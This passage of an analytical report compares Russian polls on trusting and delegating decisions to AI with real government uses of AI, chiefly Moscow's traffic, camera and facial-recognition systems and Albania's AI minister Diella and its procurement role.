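| Relies on them because AI analyses a large amount of data | 22% |
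| Is sure that neural networks are unbiased and cannot lie | 11% |
| Trusts them only in part, because AI makes mistakes or misinterprets facts too often | 19% |
| Does not trust them, to avoid coming under AI's influence | 10% |
| Does not trust them, because somebody has paid for all the answers | 3% |

The 68% is the sum of the first three rows, and about half of it is conditional. A person who relies on an answer when it links to a good source is trusting the source at least as much as the AI. Counting only unconditional trust gives 33%, and including people who trust AI in part gives 87%. The agency's total is a reasonable choice between the two.

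The increase over the year also came largely from the conditional answer, which rose from 18% to 35%. If Faves calculated the total the same way in 2025, that accounts for 17 of the 25 points. The share of respondents who believe all the answers are paid for fell about sevenfold, so it must have been roughly a fifth a year earlier.

Faves sells communications services, and its founder, Yulia Tsareva, concluded that businesses should try to appear in reputable media. The finding about authoritative sources suits a company that does this work, but it is also quite plausible, because a link lets readers check an answer.

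Most internet users in VCIOM's July survey were optimistic as well. Vesti reported that 64% expected AI to do them personally more good than harm over the next three to five years, while 19% expected more harm. Neither share had changed in half a year. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that 58% of people who used neural networks saw them as a consultant and 33% as a tool for work.

### Trusting an answer and delegating a decision

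These polls seem to contradict each other only if trust in AI is a single thing. Trusting an answer means believing that it is probably correct, and a person can still check it, ignore it or ask somebody else. Delegation removes that last step. The results look much more orderly when they are arranged by what AI would actually do:

| What AI does | Share who accept it | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a search query | 68% | Faves |
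| Explains financial terms and documents | 44% | VCIOM |
| Gives a second opinion on financial decisions | 36% | VCIOM |
| Handles routine payments | 15% | VCIOM |
| Takes over simple tasks or more in important matters | 15% | Sber and Rambler&Co |
| Helps with major financial decisions | 9% | VCIOM |
| Decides important matters alone, after checks of its reliability | 2% | Sber and Rambler&Co |
| Answers private messages automatically | Under 1% | Odnoklassniki |

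The high figures for trusting AI are compatible with the high figures for leaving decisions to people. If 68% of internet users trust AI's search answers and 80% want it to help without deciding, at least 48% must hold both views. People who ask a chatbot for advice every day but would never give it the final say are therefore common, and probably the most common type.

The trends support the distinction too. Trust in AI's search answers rose by 25 points in a year in the Faves poll, while the share who want AI everywhere rose only from 18% in 2023 to 19% in VCIOM's polls. If that kind of trust easily turned into a wish for AI to take over, the second share should have risen noticeably. The comparison is loose, because wanting AI everywhere is not quite the same as wanting it to decide, and Faves and VCIOM questioned different kinds of samples.

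But the distinction doesn't resolve the whole conflict, and the clearest exception is the 9% for major financial decisions. If Vesti's verb reflects the question, these people would only consult AI and then decide for themselves, yet even that is less popular than letting it pay the bills. The stakes also matter, regardless of who decides. Someone who takes bad advice about a mortgage can lose their home even if they made the final decision themselves, which is much worse than the nuisance of a wrong payment on an electricity bill.

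Trust in AI also varies by field when a poll doesn't ask about delegation. TASS's *To trust or not to trust* reports that 44% of the 1,600 adults in another VCIOM poll had a high level of trust in AI overall. The share was also 44% for virtual assistants such as chatbots and smart speakers, but 19% each for the economy, the social sphere and military affairs, and 18% for security. ITMO's respondents in St Petersburg made a similar distinction, and VCIOM's comparison of Russians with Americans described acceptance of AI as lower in sensitive areas. City government covers the economy, social services and a good deal of security, so some people who oppose letting AI run a city may doubt its judgement in those fields and have little interest in its advice there either.

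Private messages are a different kind of exception, because neither delegation nor high stakes can explain it. Almost half of the respondents to the Odnoklassniki poll rejected even AI's corrections to them, though corrections leave the decision to the writer and risk very little.

Differences between samples may explain some of the remaining conflict. Ozon left out everyone over 55, Faves questioned people online, and VCIOM's ethics poll reached people by phone, including some who rarely go online. No published result shows how the same people answered both a question about trusting AI's answers and one about letting it decide. VCIOM's finance poll comes closest. Its shares fall from 44% for explanations to 15% for routine payments within one sample, so different samples cannot be the whole explanation.

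Advice and decisions are also harder to separate in practice than in a questionnaire. The 11% in the Faves poll who think neural networks cannot lie have little reason to check what they read. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a mole needs a doctor, and stays at home because the answer was no, has in effect let AI decide. HSE found in 2021 that 85% of Russians wanted decisions in civil matters to stay in human hands. A mayor who signs every recommendation from a program without reading it formally meets that condition but in effect lets the program run the city.

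## Russian studies of AI in public administration

The Russian polls about delegating decisions to AI dealt mainly with health, money or private messages, but two academic studies covered AI in government. The Higher School of Economics (HSE), a university in Moscow, ran a nationwide survey in 2021. Yulia Tyurina and Svetlana Lyashko surveyed people in St Petersburg in spring 2026 for RANEPA, the presidential academy that trains civil servants. Neither study mentioned an AI mayor, so their relevance to the 77% figure depends on the exact questions used.

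### The 2021 survey on who should have the final say

Interviewers telephoned 2,007 adults in 43 regions for HSE's centre for research on civil society. Sergei Revyakin (2021), a senior researcher there, presented the results in *Влияние процессов цифровизации на права человека и развитие гражданского общества* ("The influence of digitalisation on human rights and the development of civil society"). He dates the interviews to 14–28 June 2021. A later English summary by HSE University gives August, but the sample size is identical, so this must be the same survey, and Revyakin's dates are probably right. He says the sample was representative, with an error of at most 2.5 points.

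The interviewers asked whether a person or AI systems should make the final decision on citizens' matters in the future. Their examples were a specialist for the person and, for AI, the systems behind public service and tax websites or software that enters marks in a pupil's digital profile. The English summary translates the subject as "civil issues", which sounds like lawsuits or public affairs, but the Russian phrase, вопросы граждан, is closer to individual people's dealings with the authorities. Respondents were therefore thinking about something like a tax bill, a benefit claim or a school mark, not a city's budget.

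Of those asked, 85% chose a person to have the final say. Neither the slides nor the summary breaks down the other 15%, who may have preferred AI, wanted some mixture or had no opinion. So at most 15% supported giving AI the final say.

HSE University adds that young people and people with high incomes "tend to prefer technology", without giving figures. This probably means only that these groups leaned towards AI more than others did. Read literally, it would mean that most of them chose AI, which is possible. If people under 30 are a sixth of all adults and half of them chose AI, they would account for about 8 of the 15 points, and at least 92% of everyone older would have chosen a person. But the total fits a smaller difference just as well, such as 70% of the young and 88% of the rest choosing a person.

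In the same survey, 64% said that digital technology brings society only good or more good than harm. Since 85% wanted a person to decide, at least 49% of respondents held both views, so general hostility to technology doesn't explain the 85%.

However, the order of the questions may have raised the figure. In Revyakin's slides, the AI question follows one about social ratings, in which respondents heard that in some countries people with low ratings can be barred from government jobs or refused social support. If the interviewers kept to that order, they asked about automated decisions just after describing an automated system that punishes people.

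Another poll from the same month seems to contradict HSE's. On 15 June 2021, a day after HSE's interviews began, the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported a survey by the recruitment site SuperJob under the headline *Over half of Russians back replacing deputies with artificial intelligence* (2021). Replacing members of parliament is a much bigger step than replacing a tax inspector. SuperJob's respondents may have differed from the general population, but the human alternative surely mattered too. HSE compared AI with "a specialist", a word that suggests competence, while SuperJob compared it with politicians. Some people probably supported the idea because they were unhappy with deputies, not because they wanted an algorithm to govern them. Kino Mail and Start's wording, "a person", falls somewhere between the two.

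### Trust in government AI in St Petersburg

Tyurina and Lyashko (2026) surveyed 629 adult residents of St Petersburg in March and April 2026 and published the results in *Этика применения ИИ-технологий в государственном управлении* ("The ethics of applying AI technologies in public administration"). Volunteers helped to conduct the interviews, which were in person and used a standard questionnaire. The quota sample matched the city's population in the combination of sex and age. The article gives a margin of error of 4 points, which is the figure for a random sample of this size. A quota sample is not random, since interviewers can fill a quota with whoever is willing to talk. But the method is public, and face-to-face interviews reach people who would not answer an online poll.

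Asked how much they trusted the use of AI in government bodies, residents answered:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it completely | 4.6% |
| Rather trust it | 31.6% |
| Rather distrust it | 32.0% |
| Distrust it completely | 21.3% |
| Hard to say | 10.5% |

In total, 53.3% distrusted it and 36.2% trusted it. Firm distrust was more than four times as common as firm trust, and 57.0% did not support expanding the use of AI in government.

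These shares are almost the same as those in a national VCIOM poll, apparently from 2024, in which 53% viewed AI in government administration negatively and 37% positively, according to www1.ru's *Russians Don't Want AI to Govern the State* (2025). Some of that agreement must be coincidence, because the polls differed in year, place and wording, but it suggests that St Petersburg residents are not unusually trusting of AI in government, despite the city's digital services. ITMO's survey of the city that spring found similar caution.

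The article lists no uses of AI for residents to accept or reject, so it does not show whether they would object less to a chatbot answering enquiries than to a program awarding benefits. The closest question was about the main effect that AI in government should have. Quality of life came first with 40.4%, ahead of more efficient administration (26.1%) and faster handling of requests and decisions (24.8%). Tyurina and Lyashko conclude that residents care about their own lives and not about how officials' work improves. This reading is generous, because the two answers about how the administration works got 50.9% between them, and a faster decision on a housing subsidy also improves the applicant's life. The question was also worded as if government would use AI, so residents who firmly opposed this could only choose "hard to say".

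### Responsibility and errors

The people who distrusted AI in government, about 335 of the 629, were asked why and could give several reasons:

| Reason for distrust | Share of those who distrust |
|---|---|
| Unclear who is responsible for AI's actions | 52.8% |
| Risk of errors in decisions | 44.5% |
| Impossible to understand how AI works | 39.4% |
| Threats to privacy | 34.9% |
| Fear of abuse | 34.6% |

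This table is directly relevant to the condition "even if it does better". A guarantee of better work would answer the worry about errors, at least in part, but people would still not know whom to complain to or sue. More than half of the distrustful residents (55.5%), or about 30% of everyone interviewed, did not name errors. Better performance would mostly not remove their reasons for distrusting AI in government, so a sizeable share of residents in at least one Russian city object to its legitimacy. The table is the best evidence from Russia that some of the 77% meant what they appeared to say.

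Where this objection ranks is less certain than that people hold it. In their conclusion, Tyurina and Lyashko give different figures for the same reasons without explaining the change: 50.4% for responsibility, 45.3% for errors and 37.5% for abuse, which moves up to third place. Responsibility leads errors by 8 points in the earlier figures and by 5 in the conclusion, and with 335 people, chance alone could produce the smaller gap. In the VCIOM results they cite, the two worries were practically level, with 58% naming wrong decisions and 57% the lack of anyone responsible for them.

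Tyurina and Lyashko suggest that a law assigning responsibility could solve the problem. It might help, but an official who is liable for a program's decisions will want to check them, and preferably to be able to overrule them, which would reduce the program to an adviser. A law could instead make the city pay compensation for the program's mistakes without anyone reviewing each decision. AI would then still make the decisions, and residents could sue the city, but not an official who could have decided differently.

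People seem to think about responsibility differently when they use AI themselves. In August 2026 a research agency surveyed 6,452 adults online for HSE, and HSE University's news service reported that 41% saw the effect of AI as positive and 11% as negative. According to CNews, 58% in the same study accepted responsibility for the consequences of using AI, including 70% of people with higher education and 49% of those with no more than general secondary schooling. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad recipe can take the blame because they chose to rely on it. It makes sense that the question of who is responsible becomes more pressing when a resident loses a benefit because of the city's program, since the resident did not choose to use it.

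### The risks residents named and the safeguards they want

All 629 residents could also pick the ethical risks they considered most significant. Breaches of confidentiality and the transfer of data to third parties drew 43.1% each, opaque algorithms and excessive control over the population drew 38.2% each, and discrimination against particular groups drew 18.1%. Biased data is prominent in the paper's discussion of threats but was not among the answers, and the nearest equivalent, discrimination, came last. Perhaps few residents expect an algorithm to treat a group they belong to badly, or perhaps biased data is still mainly a concern for specialists.

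Privacy tops this list, although only a third of distrustful respondents gave it as a reason. The questionnaire did not include responsibility or errors among the ethical risks, so the ranking depends on the options offered, as it did for private decisions in the Kino Mail and Start survey.

Residents then said what should be compulsory when government bodies use AI:

| Safeguard | Share who consider it compulsory |
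|---|---|
| Protection of personal data | 92.0% |
| Independent oversight of the algorithms | 87.6% |
| The possibility of appealing against AI's decisions | 87.4% |
| Human participation in decisions | 87.1% |
| Openness of decisions | 83.4% |
| An ethical code on AI for officials | 77.1% |
| Public discussion of the technology's use | 76.9% |
| Training for officials | 72.9% |
| Only Russian software | 59.7% |

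Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing to a safeguard, and few people will say that personal data needs no protection. Even the requirement for Russian software had majority support. The high percentages are therefore poor evidence of how much people would give up for each safeguard, such as whether they would wait an extra month for a decision so that a person could review it. Some Russian scholars think the country's general code of AI ethics, adopted in 2021, is enough for government, but Tyurina and Lyashko side with those who want special rules. Their questionnaire consisted largely of possible rules, so it was likely to show demand for them.

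Since 36.2% of residents trust AI in government and 87.1% consider human participation compulsory, at least 23.3% (36.2 + 87.1 − 100) hold both views, or nearly two thirds of those who trust AI. Here too, most people who trust AI would not fully delegate to it, and no more than 12.9% of residents would accept a process without a person.

### Distrust of the machine or of the government

In *Цифровое доверие как основа датацентричного управления* ("Digital trust as the basis of data-centric governance"), Sanina, Semenova, Styrin and colleagues (2025) used structural equation modelling to study trust in data-driven governance, in which officials base decisions on large collections of data. This statistical method estimates several relationships at once, including those between attitudes that no single question can measure. People who trusted government institutions more also tended to trust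 data-driven governance more, so distrust of AI in government may reflect distrust of the government rather than of AI. Trust in individual technologies was linked to trust in data-driven governance indirectly, through a broader trust in technical systems.

This is a correlation, and it concerns data in general more than AI. But it runs opposite to SuperJob's result, in which unpopular politicians seem to have made AI more attractive. The two results are compatible if people distinguish between an AI that the government uses and one that replaces it. Residents who think the mayor's office is corrupt will expect its algorithm to serve the same interests, yet they might welcome a program that the mayor could not control. "Entrusting the running of a city to AI" can mean either, and in the plot of *ИИнга* it means each in turn.

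### How much power each question would give to AI

The questions about government differ mainly in the role AI would have. In another VCIOM poll in the table, from May 2026, 59% of 1,600 adults did not want algorithms to take part in governing the country, as reported in www1.ru's *Love, Faith, and Power* (2026).

| Survey | What respondents judged | What AI would do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyurina and Lyashko, 2026 | Use of AI in government bodies | Anything from sorting letters to deciding | 53% distrust it |
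| VCIOM, May 2026 | Algorithms taking part in governing the country | Have some share in government | 59% against |
| HSE, 2021 | The final decision on citizens' matters | Settle individual cases | 85% want a person |
| Kino Mail and Start, 2026 | Running a city, even if AI does better | Take over the whole job | 77% against |
| SuperJob, 2021 | Replacing deputies | Take over a political office | More than half in favour |

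Except in SuperJob's poll, opposition is lowest where AI's role is vague and much higher where AI would clearly decide. This fits the difference in the other Russian polls between letting AI advise and letting it decide. It is harder to explain why fewer people oppose AI running a city (77%) than oppose AI having the last word in individual cases (85%). Running a city includes settling thousands of such cases, so someone who wants a person to have the last word on a tax bill ought to oppose AI running the city too.

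The eight-point difference is most likely due to what respondents had to give up by refusing AI. HSE's respondents gave up nothing by choosing a person, who could still use as much AI as they liked before making the final decision. Those who refused in the Kino Mail and Start survey were, in theory, turning down a better-run city. The ambiguity of "running a city" and differences in sampling may also explain some of the difference.

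### What has changed since 2021

HSE conducted its interviews more than a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Most respondents would have taken "AI system" to mean a voice assistant, a bank's telephone robot or the automatic parts of a government website. Most already wanted a person to make the final decision, so chatbots that invent facts can't have created that preference, although they may have given people a new argument for it.

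The available surveys don't show whether the preference has since grown or weakened. The 87.1% in St Petersburg is not directly comparable with HSE's 85%, because it covers a single city and participation by a person is a weaker demand than a final decision by one. The two VCIOM results on government, 53% negative in 2024 and 59% against in 2026, may reflect different wording rather than a rise in opposition, since taking part in governing the country sounds more ambitious than a role in administration. RANEPA has a national series with a consistent method, which Yuzhakov (2025) describes in *Цифровизация государственного управления в оценках граждан* ("The digitalisation of public administration as citizens assess it"). Its four rounds, from 2022 to 2025, found some movement in how people judge the effects and risks of digital government, but they cover digital technology as a whole.

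Responses could therefore have shifted by ten points in either direction in the five years between HSE's survey and Kino Mail's. HSE could check this fairly cheaply by putting its old question to another 2,000 people by telephone. Any change of more than about two points from the original 85% would be too large to attribute to chance.

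## What AI does in real governments: Moscow and Albania

Anyone asked whether AI should run a city has to guess what the job involves. Moscow has already handed parts of the job to software, mostly ones that few residents would call governing. In 2025, Albania's government gave an AI system the title of minister before explaining how the system would do the work.

### The tasks that make up running a city

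City government includes at least five kinds of work:

| Task | Example | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| Watching conditions | Spotting a pothole or an overflowing bin | A crew drives out for nothing, or the pothole stays |
| Answering residents | Explaining how to get a parking permit | Someone fills in the wrong form |
| Allocating money and staff | Choosing a contractor, or the order in which to clear streets | The city wastes money, or some districts wait longer |
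| Enforcing rules | Fining a speeding driver | An innocent person pays, or worse |
| Setting priorities | Spending a budget surplus on schools or on roads | Residents disagree about whether it was a mistake |

Inspectors can check a road for potholes, so engineers can count how often a camera misses one. The survey's condition that AI does the job better therefore has a clear meaning for the tasks at the top of the table, but not for setting priorities.

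A program that ranks complaints by urgency is an adviser as long as a dispatcher reads the list and can change it, but it makes the decision if repair crews simply go out in the order on their screens. Real systems do much less than the fictional ИИнга, which does nearly every task in the table and even works on the regional budget, according to Московская правда.

### Moscow's traffic signals

Moscow's Traffic Management Centre, a city agency, controls the traffic lights through a system the city began building in 2011. At junctions with adaptive signals, detectors and cameras count the approaching vehicles. A program uses the counts to calculate how long each direction should have a green light, and the equipment at the junction changes the lights. Nobody approves each change, so this is delegation. Operators in a control room can impose a different plan, and a police officer can direct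 traffic by hand.

In a simplified example, suppose the lights repeat every 90 seconds and spend 10 of those changing, which leaves 80 seconds of green. If 900 cars an hour arrive on one road and 300 on the other, dividing the green time in proportion gives them 60 and 20 seconds. If a faulty detector misses half the cars on the busy road, the program counts 450 and 300 and allots 48 and 32 seconds. A queue then grows on the busy road until somebody notices. This is annoying for drivers but easy to fix.

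Even this calculation involves a policy choice, because officials and engineers decide what the program counts. The program then applies their decision thousands of times a day. If it counts vehicles, it treats a bus with 60 passengers like a car with one driver. Counting people would give the bus more time, but pedestrians may lose out either way.

It is hard to say how much the signals have improved traffic. Moscow also introduced paid parking from 2012 and built many roads and metro lines in the same period, so a change in average citywide speed could have several causes. A fair test would be to switch the adaptive program on and off at the same junctions on comparable days and compare the delays.

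### Finding faults and answering residents

Moscow also uses image recognition to find problems such as uncollected rubbish and uncleared snow. A model trained on labelled examples analyses pictures from street and courtyard cameras and produces a category, a place and a score for how well the picture fits the category. City staff then decide whether to send somebody, and can reject a false report within a few seconds.

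Residents also report faults through Наш город ("Our City"), a city website launched in 2011. Software helps sort the messages and photographs, but the responsible department still has to fix the problem and reply. Residents have occasionally caught contractors replying with doctored photographs of repairs that nobody had made. Some people therefore have a motive to fool a program that checks these pictures, a problem that doesn't arise when a program looks for potholes.

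The city's telephone contact centre uses a voice assistant for routine calls. It converts speech into text, classifies the request, and gives a prepared answer or passes the call to a human operator. A wrong classification usually causes a short, irritating delay for the caller. The transfer to an operator matters because when Sber and Rambler&Co asked what would raise trust in neural networks, the most popular answer was being able to reach a live specialist.

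### Facial recognition

Moscow's most disputed system is facial recognition. The city tested it in 2017 and began using it widely in January 2020, on a network that had about 200,000 cameras by the early 2020s. Software converts each face in the video into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from photographs of wanted people. If two lists are similar enough, the police receive an alert. An officer decides whether to stop the person and can let them go after checking their documents.

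The officer can overrule the match, but only after the system has singled someone out. The share of alerts that are wrong depends on how many wanted people there are to find. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 million passengers a day pass the cameras in the metro and the software wrongly flags one in 100,000, producing 50 false alerts. If 100 wanted people also travel that day and the software finds 90 of them, 36% of all alerts are wrong. If only 10 wanted people travel and the same software finds 9, 85% are wrong.

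A wrong match can have serious consequences when officials believe it. In February 2023 police arrested Alexander Tsvetkov, a hydrologist, after a program found a 55% resemblance between him and a sketch of a murderer from about 20 years earlier. Plenty of people could resemble a sketch that closely, yet he spent some ten months in custody. Investigators ran the comparison themselves rather than acting on an alert from the city's cameras, but the case shows that leaving the decision to officials protects people little if those officials defer to the program.

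Critics also object to facial recognition when it identifies the right person. Nikolai Glukhin travelled on the metro in 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found photographs of him online and detained him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him for failing to give notice of a demonstration. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. The court accepted that the police had used facial recognition, which the government neither confirmed nor denied. Russia had left the Council of Europe by then and does not carry out such judgments.

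Russian courts, however, dismissed complaints by the activist Alyona Popova that the city was processing people's biometric data without consent. In 2020 a volunteer for a digital rights group bought a record of her own movements, compiled from the city's cameras, on the black market. Respondents who fear for their personal data, or fear excessive control by algorithms, can point to actual events in Moscow. Their objections would still apply under the survey's condition, since a system that recognises faces better is more useful for following people.

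### What Russian law says about automated decisions

As it stood in 2025, Article 16 of Russia's 2006 personal data law banned decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they had legal consequences for someone or otherwise affected that person's rights and lawful interests. Such decisions were allowed only if the person agreed in writing, or if a federal law permitted them and also protected the person's rights. Whoever made such a decision had to explain how it worked and what might follow from it, give the person a chance to object, and answer any objection within 30 days.

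The word "solely" leaves a large gap. When a roadside camera records a speeding car, software reads the number plate and prepares the case, and an official signs the order electronically. The owner then has to pay, appeal, or prove that somebody else was driving. The official has formally made the decision, but may not have examined the case closely. In 2016 a Moscow driver received a fine because his car's shadow had crossed a road marking. The authorities cancelled the fine after he complained.

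Moscow came close to fully automatic punishment during the pandemic. From spring 2020, people who had to isolate at home used an app called Social Monitoring, which tracked their location and required selfies at unpredictable times. Anyone who failed to respond could be fined 4,000 roubles. By late May the city had issued about 54,000 such fines, totalling about 216 million roubles. People complained that the app had malfunctioned, that selfie requests had come while they slept, or that they were too ill to respond, and the city cancelled some of the fines. A right to object helps in such cases, but a sick person still has to get the mistake corrected.

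Article 16 also protects people only from decisions about them that use their personal data. Traffic signals generally use no personal data in the relevant sense, and neither does a program that divides a road budget among districts. Such a program could affect every resident without Article 16 applying to it, so the law offers hardly any protection when a program sets priorities.

Federal law rules out an AI mayor of Moscow. The city counts as a region of Russia, and the head of a region must be a Russian citizen at least 30 years old.

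Lawmakers have also been adding rules for AI. A federal law started a five-year experiment in Moscow in July 2020 that let participating companies develop AI with anonymised personal data. Vladimir Putin signed a general law regulating AI in July 2026. Because Article 16 of the personal data law allows exceptions in federal laws, a new federal law can permit a particular kind of automated decision without changing the article.

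### How Diella became a minister

Albania's AI minister started out as a chatbot. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) launched Diella on 19 January 2025 on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. The name comes from the Albanian word for "sun". Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* ("Albanian minister created with AI to fight corruption") that the agency used technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The Swiss journalist Anliker writes that the first version answered citizens' questions and guided them through online services. A few months later it gained a voice and the appearance of a woman in traditional dress from northern Albania. The face and voice are those of the actress Anila Bisha, so Diella resembles a living person, as ИИнга does in the comedy.

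On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his new cabinet. The law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes Diella's main duty as overseeing public tenders by assessing every bid independently and objectively. Rama promised "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption".

Sources also differ on Diella's title. The law firm Akin Gump calls Diella the minister for public procurement. *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), an overview by another law firm, McCarthy Tétrault, gives the formal title as minister of state for artificial intelligence. *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*, from the news site Periskopi, refers to a state minister for innovation and public administration. The government's later use of "AI minister" fits McCarthy Tétrault's version best.

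Rama had political reasons to want a striking reform. Corruption has repeatedly held back Albania's attempts to join the European Union, according to Global Finance, and Anliker reports that Rama's target for membership is 2030. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025) saw the appointment as a bold attempt to display innovation and European modernity while Albania was trying to open the remaining chapters of its accession talks.

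To run a public tender, officials describe what they want to buy, set a maximum price, publish the tender, check which bidders qualify, compare the bids and choose a winner. A program that compares the bids fairly can still produce a corrupt result. If an official has written the requirements so that only a friend's company meets them, the program will correctly identify that company as the only suitable bidder. To prevent this, AI would have to examine the requirements and the price limit too, and somebody would have to act on its warnings.

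In autumn 2025 outsiders could not tell which stages Diella would handle. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decisions, noted in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that the government had not published details of how the software would work. It still thought it likely that Diella would at least partly decide which bids won, and considered this a real difference from earlier AI candidates and councillors. Their creators wanted them to propose policies or monitor what voters wanted, which is a less direct kind of power than choosing who gets a contract.

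### Who is responsible for Diella

Rama is directly responsible for the virtual minister, Diella, according to the German broadcaster DW. President Bajram Begaj's decree on the new government did not make the computer program legally answerable for anything. Rama also has more reason than anyone to praise Diella, but citizens who object to something it does can at least blame a human politician.

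The appointment caused an uproar when parliament met on 18 September 2025. Rama gave Diella the floor during the debate on his programme, and the avatar appeared on the chamber's screens. DW reports that it told lawmakers in a synthetic voice, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members soon began shouting and banging on their desks, and some walked out.

Sali Berisha, leader of the opposition Democratic Party, accused the president of seriously violating the constitution, and the party announced that it would challenge the decree in the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi. It also objected to a rule change that only the majority had voted for. Diella was still using the title fourteen months later, so a court had probably not annulled the appointment by then. The lack of an annulment would not mean that judges had approved of an AI minister, since a court can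 dismiss a case without ruling on its substance. With Rama legally responsible, a court could also treat the title as little more than a name for one of his projects.

Diella's speech also included the argument that it has no personal ambitions or interests. Even if that is true, a program without interests of its own can serve those of whoever controls it. Opposition lawmakers warned that the government could manipulate Diella, Global Finance reports. Rama did little to reassure them when he next announced, in late October 2025, that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children". He meant AI assistants that would advise only the members of parliament from his own Socialist Party, with one for each member, according to McCarthy Tétrault.

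An AI minister might also help human ministers avoid blame. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes an observer's joke that governments will "blame the bot" for unpopular decisions. It also cites the term "avatar democracy" for politics in which accountability becomes a performance. St Petersburg residents who distrusted AI in government most often complained that it was unclear who was responsible for its actions.

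Rama, the only prime minister with an AI minister, now largely agrees with the critics that AI lacks the right to govern. At the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026 he said that "no machine carries democratic legitimacy" and that no algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility. He said every decision that affects the public must be backed by a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held to account. *Rama* (2026), a report in the Kosovo newspaper Zëri, still calls Diella the minister of artificial intelligence. Many of the 77% in the Kino Mail and Start survey might fully agree with Rama's speech.

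### The investigation of the agency that built it

By the time of the UN speech, prosecutors had opened a major investigation into AKSHI, which created Diella. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, reported on the investigation in summer 2026, and Albanian media covered its findings at length. 24 Orë's article *OCCRP* says that the investigation concerns rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group. Gazeta Telegraf's headline, *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere* ("Kidnapping and bribes in wine boxes"), mentions further accusations.

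An investigation does not establish guilt, and the accusations concern people at the agency. They are not evidence that Diella gave anyone a contract. Some headlines blur this distinction, such as Pérez's, which describes the AI minister itself as entangled in a tender scheme. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* ("Albania: the Diella scam, an AI to hide corruption"), went further in January and called Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money. It is much harder to establish that anyone intended Diella as a smokescreen than that someone rigged a tender.

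The investigation weakens the main argument for Diella. People who build and maintain a system can change its instructions, its data or the records of what it did. If some of them rig tenders, replacing a tender committee with their software makes corruption possible where fewer people can see it. Moscow's cameras raise a similar problem, because the illegal sale of data on a woman's movements required a person with access, however well the software worked.

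Anliker had already reported a crisis of credibility and a lawsuit after Diella's first six months in office. In *Albania's AI Turn* (April 2026), Hasanaliaj asked who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions, and whether Albania was becoming a surveillance state without oversight. An expert quoted by DW had argued that a country investing in AI must also invest in supervising it. Outside checks on the software would be one remedy, but the government would have to grant access to the code, the data and a log of the decisions.

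### What Diella was doing in November 2026

*ИИнга* said in November 2026 that Albania "had" its own AI minister. The past tense was premature, because on 17 November, the day the survey results appeared, Albania's public broadcaster ran an article by Kalemi (2026) headlined *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* ("Minister Diella presents the new model of centralised procurement"). The presentation was a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* ("Less bureaucracy").

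Rama spoke at the same event, and his speech is the best guide to what Diella does and does not do. The government's press agency published it as Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* ("The new model of centralised procurement"). A central purchasing body will plan and carry out procurement for ministries, with help from the United Nations procurement service, UNOPS. Rama said that the government was ready to *begin* building a new electronic procurement system. In that system, Diella is to have these functions:

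| Stage | Diella's planned part |
|---|---|
| Bidders' documents | Gather the information on each business from more than 40 public registers |
| Requirements | Supervise how officials write the technical specifications |
| Price limit | Supervise the calculation of the maximum price |
| Bids | Supervise how officials examine and evaluate them |

The plan sensibly covers the requirements and the price limit, which an official can use to favour a company before anybody submits a bid. Collecting documents automatically could also save businesses much time, and people can check the results. However, "supervise" is vague. It could mean that Diella flags a suspicious specification for an official to read, or that no tender goes ahead without its approval. In its introduction to the speech, the agency says that technology will support every part of the process and that decision-making will remain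 human, which favours the first reading.

All this was still a plan fourteen months after the appointment. Diella could hardly have been assessing every bid independently, as Rama promised in 2025, if work on the system for doing so had not yet started. AKSHI may have tried out some functions on a small scale. The only work Diella has clearly done is guiding people through online services and appearing in speeches and videos.

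Rama's speech included impressive figures on Albanian procurement, but they are little evidence of Diella's effect. Negotiated procedures without a prior notice fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025. In 2025, 23% of contracts received only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU. SIGMA, a programme that assesses public administration for the European Commission, gave Albania 81 points out of 100, the highest score in the region. Diella held its title for less than four months of 2025, and the fall in negotiated procedures took place over 13 years, during which the government brought its procurement law closer to EU rules. A contract with two bids can also be corrupt if the bidders have agreed who will win.

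Small and medium-sized companies won 93% of Albanian contracts, about twice the EU's 46%. Rama used this to reject the claim that only a handful of people have access to public money, though he admitted that the EU's economy has a different structure. The share of contracts is weak evidence against that claim, because seven large contracts out of a hundred could be worth more than the other 93 together. The share of the money would be a better measure.

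Diella's role may be shrinking in one sense while its workload grows. On 2 November Rama said it had become a "servant" that takes on part of the work and brings the administration closer to people, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Rama*. He was speaking beside the human minister of public administration, Adea Pirdeni. The emphasis was similar on 17 November. *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kiko, 2026) reports that Diella would help businesses. A second virtual assistant for procurement, Gjoni, is due to join Diella soon (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*), but nobody seems to have proposed making it a minister.

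### Titles and actual power

None of the systems in Moscow has a title, but some of them have more direct influence on people's lives than Diella:

| System | Task | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive traffic signals, Moscow | Allocating time on the road | Software, unless an operator or police officer steps in |
| Fault detection, Moscow | Watching conditions | City staff |
| Telephone assistant, Moscow | Answering residents | Software for routine calls, operators for others |
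| Facial recognition, Moscow | Enforcing rules | A police officer |
| Speed cameras, Moscow | Enforcing rules | An official who signs the order |
| Diella on e-Albania | Answering residents | Software for guidance |
| Diella in procurement, as planned | Allocating money | Officials, according to the government |

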